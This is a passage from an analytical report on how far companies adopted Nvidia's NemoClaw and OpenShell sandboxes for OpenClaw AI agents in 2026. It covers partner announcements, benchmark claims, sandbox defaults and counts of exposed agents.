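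By autumn, Red Hat had been working on the integration for months. At the launch, it said it was working with Nvidia on both NemoClaw and OpenShell. In June, Channel Post MEA's *Red Hat and NVIDIA Support a New Class of Autonomous Agents* described the joint engineering on OpenShell as "underway". At the end of October, Hof (2026) still wrote in *Red Hat introduces sandbox for OpenClaw agents* that Red Hat "is integrating" it. The article reports an interview with two Red Hat employees and carries a disclosure notice.

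One integration does involve NemoClaw by name. In May the software company Solo.io added support for it to kagent, a system for running agents on Kubernetes, the standard open-source software for managing programs across many servers. Cloud Native Now's *Solo.io Extends kagent Runtime to NemoClaw Governance Framework for AI Agents* reports that Solo.io originally developed kagent. In the announcement, which TechIntelPro's *Solo.io Brings NemoClaw to Production Agentic Runtime for Kubernetes* (2026) reproduces, Solo.io wrote that leading retailers, banks and telecommunications companies trust kagent. That claim is about kagent and doesn't show that those companies use NemoClaw.

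### The LangChain blueprint

LangChain, which makes widely used software for building agents, was a launch partner for OpenShell and Nvidia's wider Agent Toolkit in March, according to VentureBeat. On 8 July LangChain (2026) announced a NemoClaw blueprint developed with Nvidia. It combines LangChain's open-source harness, Deep Agents Code, with OpenShell and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra model. Nvidia's website offers a one-line command to install it.

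LangChain's engineers ran Nemotron 3 Ultra through the company's own public benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks for agents, and studied the records of each run to find where the model did badly (Mitchell, 2026, *NVIDIA & LangChain launch open stack for AI agents*). They then changed the standing instructions, the tool descriptions and the software that passes messages between the model and its tools, without retraining the model.

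The companies said the tuned version was the most accurate of the open models on the benchmark. They also said it matched the best closed model on business tasks, at one-tenth of the inference cost per run of leading closed models. Makers offer closed models only as a service. In Mitchell's account, the companies did not name the closed models in the cost comparison or give the prices.

The saving depends on how often the agent succeeds, because failed runs also cost money. Suppose a closed model costs $1 a run and succeeds 80% of the time, while the open model costs 10 cents and succeeds 50% of the time. Dividing cost by success rate gives $1.25 per completed task for the closed model and 20 cents for the open one. These figures leave out the time people spend finding and correcting failures, which could easily cost more than the model.

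The claim of equal performance is harder to accept without tests on tasks that LangChain had not used for tuning. LangChain used its benchmark to find the weaknesses it then fixed, so the tuned version may do better on those tasks than on a company's own work. The saving comes from a cheaper model and a harness tuned to suit it. NemoClaw's sandbox does not appear to contribute to the saving, and developers who already use Deep Agents can adopt the tuned settings directly.

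Mitchell reports that Nvidia said Abridge, Amdocs and Box were embedding specialised agents in their platforms, but it isn't clear whether those agents ran inside NemoClaw. The consulting firm EY was expanding its work helping clients set up the new blueprint, so it has an interest in the blueprint's success. Baseten, Crusoe Cloud, DeepInfra, Fireworks, Nebius and Together AI offered hosted access to Nemotron 3 Ultra, which customers can use without installing NemoClaw. Many companies would need hosted access because a model with 550 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) is too large for an ordinary office machine.

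### OpenClaw's own enterprise version

On 29 September OpenClaw's developers released OpenClaw Enterprise, a system for companies built with Red Hat and Nvidia. The technology site The New Stack headlined its report "Think of it as Kubernetes for agents", according to ClawBeat's *Think of it as Kubernetes for agents* (2026). The comparison refers to managing many agents for many users from one place. NemoClaw's original purpose was only to install a single agent safely.

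Lin (2026) writes in *OpenClaw Enterprise*, the launch post on OpenClaw's website, that deployment of agents like OpenClaw "remains limited" almost a year after it first appeared, and that IT departments in most organisations ban them by default. This comes from feedback to OpenClaw's developers, so it is weaker evidence than a survey of security chiefs would be, but people promoting an agent have little reason to exaggerate how many companies forbid it. General interest had also faded by then. At the end of August, Franzen (2026) wrote in *OpenClaw 2.0 is here*, for VentureBeat, that enthusiasm for OpenClaw had "cooled off substantially" since March.

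OpenClaw Enterprise began at OpenAI, which had hired OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, in February. OpenAI later donated the system to the independent OpenClaw Foundation. Goodtech's *OpenClaw Enterprise* (2026) notes that the system is free under the MIT licence, which lets companies use and change the code with few conditions. Lin considered it ready for "internal pilot workloads" and expected version 1.0 by the end of the year.

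Red Hat and OpenAI were piloting OpenClaw Enterprise internally. Lin quotes an OpenAI engineer, RJ Marsan, who called an OpenClaw agent named Androidclaw "kinda game changing". The agent can find the change that broke a piece of software, write a fix and add it to the code. Marsan's account of its work at OpenAI is first-hand, but OpenAI started the project and employs OpenClaw's creator.

Lin does not mention NemoClaw or OpenShell. Companies can choose which sandbox to use with OpenClaw Enterprise, so they could presumably use OpenShell. But Nvidia's part in the project is not evidence that anyone uses NemoClaw. OpenClaw Enterprise may even reduce demand for NemoClaw, because it gives companies another free system designed to run OpenClaw for hundreds of employees.

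### Nvidia's December announcement

On 1 December, at a conference in Washington, Nvidia announced software and hardware to make agents faster and safer. It said the adopters of OpenShell included ten US companies: CrowdStrike, Databricks, EY, IBM, Nous Research, Palantir, Perplexity, Rockwell Automation, ServiceNow and Skild AI. The announcement's four-point summary has one point about OpenShell and does not mention NemoClaw.

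Nvidia used "adopted" for work at different stages. Delgado (2026), in *NVIDIA Local AI Systems Give America Private, Secure Access*, an Nvidia blog post from the same day, says that ServiceNow built its Arc desktop agent on OpenShell from the start. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, was due to offer OpenShell in a test version of its Windows app later that week, so Nvidia counted it as an adopter before its customers could use the feature. Delgado mentions NemoClaw only in a list of suggested projects for owners of Nvidia's new laptops.

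Nvidia also claimed much wider use of OpenShell. Barkley had written in November that "hundreds of organizations" had put it to use. In *英伟达推出OpenShell，并免费开放给行业*, a report for the Chinese site DoNews, 杨 (2026) writes that Nvidia vice president Justin Boitano repeated the figure on 1 December and named Anthropic among the organizations. Nvidia and Anthropic demonstrated OpenShell working with a version of Anthropic's Claude agents that customers host themselves. This integration is real, but it doesn't show that Anthropic runs its own agents in OpenShell.

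Nvidia's figure of hundreds of organisations is believable, because the software is free and companies can download and test it in an afternoon. Nvidia has not said how it counted them or how many went beyond testing. The figure also does not show how many organisations use NemoClaw, because companies such as SAP and ServiceNow use OpenShell without it.

### Trials and production use

The table below shows the furthest stage that these announcements support for each company. Unfinished integrations count as integrations, and statements of adoption without further detail count as partnerships.

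| Furthest stage | NemoClaw by name | OpenShell | Other software, or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks | Adobe, Cisco, Salesforce | | |
| Announced partnership | EY, Synopsys | Canonical, Databricks, IBM, Microsoft, Palantir, Rockwell Automation, Skild AI | Baseten, Crusoe Cloud, DeepInfra, Fireworks, Nebius, Together AI |
| Product integration | Cadence, Dassault Systèmes, Flexcompute, LangChain, Luminary, Neural Concept, Nous Research, nTop, P-1 AI, PhysicsX, Siemens, Solo.io, Synera | Anthropic, CrowdStrike, Google, Perplexity, Red Hat, SAP, ServiceNow | Abridge, Amdocs, Box |
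| Trial | Foxconn | | OpenAI (OpenClaw Enterprise) |
| Production | None documented | Possibly Nvidia, through Cadence's ChipStack | |

Some of these companies are classified generously. Nvidia described the seven smaller engineering companies as building agents with NemoClaw, but did not indicate how far they had got. Nous Research is included because NemoClaw can install its agent, Hermes, in place of OpenClaw.

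Foxconn, the electronics manufacturer, is the only company in the table with an announced NemoClaw trial. In June Nvidia said that Foxconn was piloting NemoClaw in two healthcare products, Nurabot and CoDoctor, in which teams of agents help with clinical reasoning, paperwork and care coordination. Foxconn was also using a NemoClaw blueprint to build MoMClaw, an agent that reads factory sensors and proposes actions. These are demanding uses for alpha software, and a published account of the pilot's results would be more informative than another list of partners.

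The closest thing to production use is at Nvidia itself. In June it was the first customer to use ChipStack, which Cadence secures with OpenShell, to check its own chip designs without human direction. Mistakes in those designs would be serious for Nvidia, but it made OpenShell and has engineers who can repair it, so its experience is weak evidence of how an ordinary customer would fare. Jensen Huang also said in March that people use OpenClaw throughout Nvidia, according to The Next Platform's *The Open Agentic AI World According To Nvidia*, but it is unclear how many of those agents run inside NemoClaw.

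The announcements contain none of the details that would confirm a production deployment of NemoClaw, such as the number of agents, the work they do, how long they have run or what went wrong. Nvidia has a strong commercial reason to publicise a satisfied customer, so the lack of a detailed example after almost nine months suggests that production use was rare, at least among its partners. Unreported deployments may exist, because companies rarely publish details of their security arrangements and a team can install free software without telling Nvidia.

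### Analysts' and vendors' advice

Supporters of NemoClaw tended to compare it with the commercial versions of earlier free software. In the TechRadar opinion column *Why Nvidia's NemoClaw signals the true enterprise agent era*, Chaudhary (2026) called it an enterprise distribution of OpenClaw. Presidio, an IT services company that stands to earn money from helping clients install such systems, likened it to an "enterprise browser" for a new kind of web. The company also said that large companies adopted Linux once Red Hat sold them support contracts, security patches and guarantees of how long each version would last.

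Presidio's comparison with Linux weakens the case for NemoClaw. Nvidia provides patches, but the software is in alpha and Nvidia promises no response time. A company that needs overnight phone support would not get it from a free download. In that respect, NemoClaw at the end of 2026 was closer to Linux before Red Hat than to the supported Linux that Red Hat sold.

The analyst firm Lopez Research was blunter, writing that "NemoClaw is not a product." It called NemoClaw a reference stack, meaning an example of how to fit several tools together, which leaves the buyer responsible for making it work. But the firm also gave a good reason to try it. Meta and many other companies told employees not to use OpenClaw on work computers, but people kept using it. Lopez Research argued that bans fail when a tool is useful enough, so companies should offer a controlled alternative. This argument is persuasive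 only if employees also find the controlled version useful, and Conway's review in the spring suggests they may not.

Buyers may also worry about depending on Nvidia. Constellation Research's *Nvidia GTC 2026* (2026) interpreted the launch partly as a way to sell DGX Spark and DGX Station computers. Customers would build agents on these desktop machines and later move them to larger Nvidia systems. NemoClaw locks customers in only loosely, since the code is open and they can choose other companies' models. But Nvidia controls the project, and by late November it was already steering users towards a new way of running it.

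Nvidia has partly addressed this concern for OpenShell. On 10 November it donated the software to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, the non-profit that also oversees Kubernetes. The foundation accepted it as a "Sandbox" project, a term for its entry level that is unrelated to sandboxing agents (CNCF, 2026). Barkley wrote that the organisations building OpenShell into their products will govern it. That would give companies that depend on OpenShell some protection if Nvidia lost interest. Nvidia did not include NemoClaw in the donation.

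Watt (2026), in *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation to advance an open future*, presents Red Hat's support as a way to bring security and proper governance to agents in production. Red Hat has assigned engineers to both OpenClaw and OpenShell and hopes to sell the resulting platform, so its position is not neutral. It still suggests a sensible option for cautious buyers, who could test NemoClaw now on work without sensitive data and wait for a supported product built on OpenShell before giving an agent access to anything important.

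## Changes in how OpenClaw agents are deployed

NemoClaw could have changed how people run OpenClaw even if few companies put NemoClaw into production, for example by leading OpenClaw's developers to isolate the agent. Nobody seems to have published a survey of how people run OpenClaw, so the evidence comes from documentation, release notes, available services and internet scans. These sources clearly show what OpenClaw did by default, but provide much less information about how many people changed the default.

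### Isolation before NemoClaw

OpenClaw had an optional sandbox two months before NemoClaw's launch. *Sandboxing*, a documentation file from 12 January 2026, when the agent was called Clawdbot, explains how to run its tools inside Docker containers. Unless the owner turned the sandbox on, the tools ran directly on the computer. The developers warned that the sandbox was "not a perfect security boundary", but said it limited the damage when the model did "something dumb".

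At the end of January, the Hacker News user eric-burel told newcomers to turn on OpenClaw's sandbox immediately. Another user replied that people typically ran OpenClaw in external sandboxes and that trusting the built-in one would be a mistake. A third recommended a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Hacker News readers are probably more careful than most OpenClaw users, so external sandboxes may be typical only among people like them.

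NanoClaw came out on 31 January, just over six weeks before NemoClaw. It runs agents in containers by design, so users don't have to find and change a setting. In August, Franzen suggested in VentureBeat that NanoClaw might suit organisations that wanted a narrower security boundary than OpenClaw 2.0 offered.

Other people were building isolated versions of OpenClaw itself. *Docker Sandbox*, the documentation for a third-party setup that was online by 10 March, describes containers running inside a virtual machine. In the recommended arrangement, only the agent's web search, web fetching and GitHub tools can go online. This control is cruder than OpenShell's list of addresses and programs but has much the same purpose.

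A few days before NemoClaw's launch, OpenClaw Newsletter (2026) reported on Klaus, a new service offering OpenClaw already set up on virtual machines. The same issue listed an analysis in which Tachyon argued that traditional sandboxes would not contain OpenClaw. So developers were discussing a ready-made, isolated OpenClaw and the main objection to it before they could try Nvidia's version.

Security specialists gave similar advice. According to Penligent, a security vendor, Microsoft's February guidance treated the environment an agent runs in as the real security boundary once the agent has lasting credentials and can run commands. Sophos' *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security* calls OpenClaw a research project that people can run safely only in a disposable sandbox with no sensitive data. In February, Fortune (2026) also expected companies to be slow to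 adopt OpenClaw.

### OpenClaw's sandbox and its default setting

NemoClaw puts all of OpenClaw inside OpenShell. OpenClaw's built-in sandbox leaves the main process on the host computer and runs only the agent's tools, such as those that run commands or edit files, in a container. Niu and colleagues found in their attack tests that a malicious plugin's code runs in the main process. The built-in sandbox would therefore leave that code on the host, while NemoClaw would at least confine it to OpenShell.

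The built-in sandbox is stricter in other respects. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*, in a version from May, says that the sandbox's Docker containers have no network connection unless the owner adds one. Without one, ordinary package installations fail, whereas NemoClaw's Balanced policy allows access to the main download sites. The owner can sandbox every conversation or only those outside the main chat, such as group chats. Some owners had to build the container image themselves first, which may have discouraged the less technical ones.

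On 23 March, a week after NemoClaw's launch, OpenClaw's developers let users replace Docker with other kinds of sandbox. realvco's *v2026.3.22* (2026), a third-party summary of the release, lists OpenShell as one of the new options, along with remote machines reached over SSH. Docker remained the default for users who turned sandboxing on. The OpenShell option let OpenClaw users run Nvidia's enforcement software without NemoClaw, although in May the option did not yet support OpenClaw's sandboxed browser.

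Zheng, Tan and Lin (2026), in *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users*, describe a bigger change that spring. They write that from versions 2026.3.31 and 2026.4.1, OpenClaw automatically runs commands in its sandbox if the owner has not configured where they should run and "a runtime environment is present". They date the sandbox itself to version 2026.1.5, which fits the January documentation.

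According to the release notes in *npm openclaw 2026.3.31*, OpenClaw now chooses automatically where to run such commands, and picks the sandbox "only when a sandbox runtime exists". Installing Docker is probably not enough to get sandboxing, because the May documentation says that sandboxing is off by default and that tools run on the host when it is off. The March change most likely sends commands to a sandbox only if the owner has already turned sandboxing on.

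The documentation that shipped with OpenClaw's June package still described sandboxing as optional, and a page that OpenClaw's developers reviewed on 27 August said it was off by default. Zheng and colleagues' wording is defensible because they included the condition about a runtime. However, they wrote their guide for people without technical knowledge, some of whom may now believe they have a sandbox when they don't.

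### What version 2.0 changed

OpenClaw's developers released version 2.0, officially v2026.8.1, on 30 August. In the launch post, they wrote that it contained roughly half of all the code changes ever merged into the project. They mainly emphasized its easier installation, rebuilt browser app and shared sessions for teams. The post does not mention Nvidia or NemoClaw.

OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* still made substantial security changes. Its release notes describe four permission levels for sessions: read-only, guarded, workspace and full access. Only administrators can grant full access. Approvals also became more specific, so permission to run a script no longer holds if the script changes after the owner reviews it. But existing conversations kept their old settings, so upgrading did not by itself restrict an agent that had been running since the winter.

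Version 2.0 can also keep some credentials away from the model. OpenClaw inserts the real value into an approved web request as it goes out, much as OpenShell does with the keys for cloud models. This protects only commands that run on the host computer and use OpenClaw's proxy. It doesn't cover containers, so an owner who sandboxes the agent's tools in Docker loses the protection. OpenClaw also stores the values unencrypted and relies on file permissions to protect them.

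"Direct execution remains the default", according to the notes on sandboxing. Owners could now put sessions on other machines in separate containers, but only if they opted in. A September copy of OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* describes a new installation as a personal assistant that serves one trusted operator and runs commands on the host "without prompts". It gives companies two commands to check whether they have set up something stricter.

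According to the same page, people who already use OpenShell can connect it to OpenClaw as a sandbox, but OpenClaw "does not need to be wrapped in one". NemoClaw wraps OpenClaw in OpenShell. So by September at least, OpenClaw's developers treated Nvidia's enforcement software as one option among several and did not think their users needed NemoClaw's arrangement.

By 14 March, before NemoClaw's launch, the OpenClaw project had publicly thanked Nvidia for lending engineers to review and fix its security problems, according to Inshorts' *OpenClaw thanks NVIDIA for lending engineers to solve security issues*. Nvidia describes its contribution as code and guidance on isolating models, managing access to local data and checking code from the community.

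In a later post, OpenClaw's developers also credit the collaboration for two additions to ClawHub. Each published skill now carries a Skill Card, which records who published it, what it can do and what the marketplace's checks found. SkillSpector, an Nvidia scanner, helps with those checks. These additions address the malicious skills of early 2026 more directly than NemoClaw does, but scanners are far from solving the problem because they often disagree about which skills are malicious. Zheng and colleagues cite an analysis of 67,453 submissions that compared three scanners. For more than 80% of the skills flagged as malicious, only one scanner had flagged them, and all three agreed on just 0.69%.

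Other companies besides Nvidia also influenced OpenClaw. Its blog reports that the security company Trail of Bits did a broad audit through an OpenAI initiative called Patch the Planet.

### Practice late in the year

By late 2026 people had more ways to isolate OpenClaw than in the winter, but only NemoClaw and OpenShell were new kinds of arrangement.

| Where OpenClaw runs | Before 16 March 2026 | Late 2026 |
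|---|---|---|
| Directly on the owner's computer | The default | Still the default |
| Separate or virtual machine | Advised by experienced users | Also an option for individual sessions |
| Container | Optional Docker sandbox; third-party setups | Optional Docker or Podman sandbox |
| NemoClaw or OpenShell | Not available | Available, with an unknown number of users |
| Hosted service | Klaus | Several routes, including temporary cloud machines |

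The hosted options vary in how much they protect. E2B, which rents out cloud sandboxes, publishes instructions for running OpenClaw on its service. OpenClaw can also send coding work to a temporary cloud machine that holds no permanent credentials. Moving an agent off the owner's laptop protects the files there, but the agent can still misuse any email account the owner connects to it, as it can with NemoClaw.

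Most OpenClaw installations were probably outside NemoClaw. Around the start of April, OpenClaw Newsletter reported 1.7 million weekly downloads of OpenClaw from npm. As with container pulls, updates and automated tests inflate the figure. Before version 2.0, the developers had shipped 106 releases in 230 days, so a diligent user might have downloaded three in a week. But even at ten downloads a week per active installation, there would have been 170,000 installations. Judging by its public figures, NemoClaw had several tens of thousands at the very most. Some of the other installations were surely in containers or virtual machines, but npm's figures don't separate those from installations running directly on a laptop.

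Security writers were still worried about OpenClaw in the autumn. *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams* (Perry, 2026), published on 11 November, described it as useful but a major security challenge. This is an opinion column and not a measurement, but it would be odd to publish it if most companies had already solved the problem.

### Counts of exposed agents

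In early 2026, the security ratings company SecurityScorecard found more than 135,000 OpenClaw agents exposed to the internet. This is the best-known figure for unsafe deployment. *From laptop to organization*, a United Nations University blog post, repeats it and argues that software designed for one user becomes a security failure when a whole organisation relies on it.

SecurityScorecard does not appear to have published a later count by the same method, so there is no reliable trend. In about late May, OpenClaw News, a site written by an AI assistant, reported in a headline that 245,000 servers had been exposed, and linked the number to four vulnerabilities found by the security company Cyera. That number is about 80% higher than SecurityScorecard's, but it is not good evidence of a rise during NemoClaw's first months, because the site is a weak source, the headline gives no method, and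 the two counts may include different things.

The number of exposed agents depends on how exposure is defined. Zheng and colleagues cite an investigation by the journalist Brian Krebs, published in March, that found hundreds of exposed OpenClaw control pages leaking complete configuration files with keys and passwords. Agents that leak their owners' credentials are a bigger problem than agents that only respond to a scanner, but they seem to have been far less common.

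Even a good series of scans would be weak evidence about sandboxing. A scan finds agents that accept connections from the internet, so it misses an unsandboxed agent on a laptop behind a home router, which is probably the most common arrangement. It also counts a well-isolated agent on a rented server if the owner left the port open. The count could also fall for reasons unrelated to sandboxing. By September, OpenClaw accepted connections only from its own computer by default, and owners had to set up authentication before it would accept connections from others.

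### NemoClaw beyond OpenClaw

Nvidia has made NemoClaw less dependent on OpenClaw by letting it install Hermes or LangChain's Deep Agents Code instead. OpenShell applies its rules from outside the agent, so most of them can stay the same when the agent changes. Each new agent still needs its own installation steps and a list of the addresses it uses.

In March, Nvidia presented NemoClaw as a safer way to run one very popular agent, OpenClaw, but by late November the company was presenting it as a general platform for running agents on Nvidia hardware. On the product page, Nvidia now invites customers to "Use Any Coding Agent" and includes RTX Spark laptops among the suggested machines. It also offers a model router, which chooses between local and cloud models within the owner's privacy and security limits.

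Nvidia's work on agent security broadened in the same way during September and October, with its part in OpenClaw Enterprise and CrowdStrike's work on OpenShell. In November, Nvidia gave OpenShell, but not NemoClaw, to an independent foundation. According to its product page, Nvidia also contributes to the Open Secure AI Alliance, through which it shares security research and tools.

These steps suggest that Nvidia came to see OpenShell as the part worth spreading, and NemoClaw as one convenient way to install it. They also make NemoClaw's effect on OpenClaw harder to measure, because a new NemoClaw user in November might have been running Hermes instead of OpenClaw, and a new OpenShell user might never have used NemoClaw.

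### Whether NemoClaw caused the change

If NemoClaw had driven a move towards isolation, the main alternatives should have appeared after 16 March, OpenClaw's developers should have made a sandbox the default or named NemoClaw as a reason for their changes, and a noticeable share of OpenClaw users should have switched to NemoClaw. The best evidence for such an effect is the OpenShell option that OpenClaw added a week after the launch, but it shows Nvidia's influence more than NemoClaw's. OpenClaw is very unlikely to have added the option without Nvidia, whose engineers were already helping OpenClaw before NemoClaw came out. The same release also added SSH sandboxes, which have nothing to do with Nvidia.

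The credential protection in version 2.0 is even weaker evidence. It resembles OpenShell's, but keeping secrets away from a program that might leak them is an old idea, and the developers could easily have thought of it themselves after the password thefts over the winter.

There were already plenty of isolated versions of OpenClaw, and plenty of people asking for them, before Nvidia launched NemoClaw, which suggests that it followed a change already under way rather than starting one. The earlier options included OpenClaw's optional sandbox, NanoClaw, the container setups and Klaus. The security failures of January and February gave people an obvious reason to want isolation, and government pressure added to the demand in March, when China restricted OpenClaw at state agencies, state-owned companies and banks.

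NemoClaw might also have made little difference to ordinary practice. OpenClaw's most important default was the same in September as in January: the agent ran commands directly on the user's computer. This doesn't show how many people changed the defaults. NemoClaw may have mattered a good deal to owners of a DGX Spark, or to people who had failed to set up Docker on their own, without affecting OpenClaw's documentation.

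Changes in use could have causes unrelated to security. Techzine's *Will OpenClaw regain relevance with the 2.0 release?* reports that by August the abilities that made OpenClaw famous were available almost everywhere. If some owners of unprotected agents moved to other products, the remaining OpenClaw users would look more careful on average even if none of them had changed anything.

The evidence suggests that NemoClaw followed the move towards isolation and made little difference to OpenClaw's defaults. Nvidia did influence OpenClaw, mainly through its engineers, its work on skills and the OpenShell option. NemoClaw also improved on most of the earlier arrangements, because it sandboxes the whole agent and controls connections by program as well as by address. OpenClaw's developers may be able to tell whether many people benefited, because version 2.0 added anonymous usage statistics for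 users who agree to share them. If those statistics record which sandbox is in use, publishing them would give the first direct count, although people who volunteer their data may not be typical.
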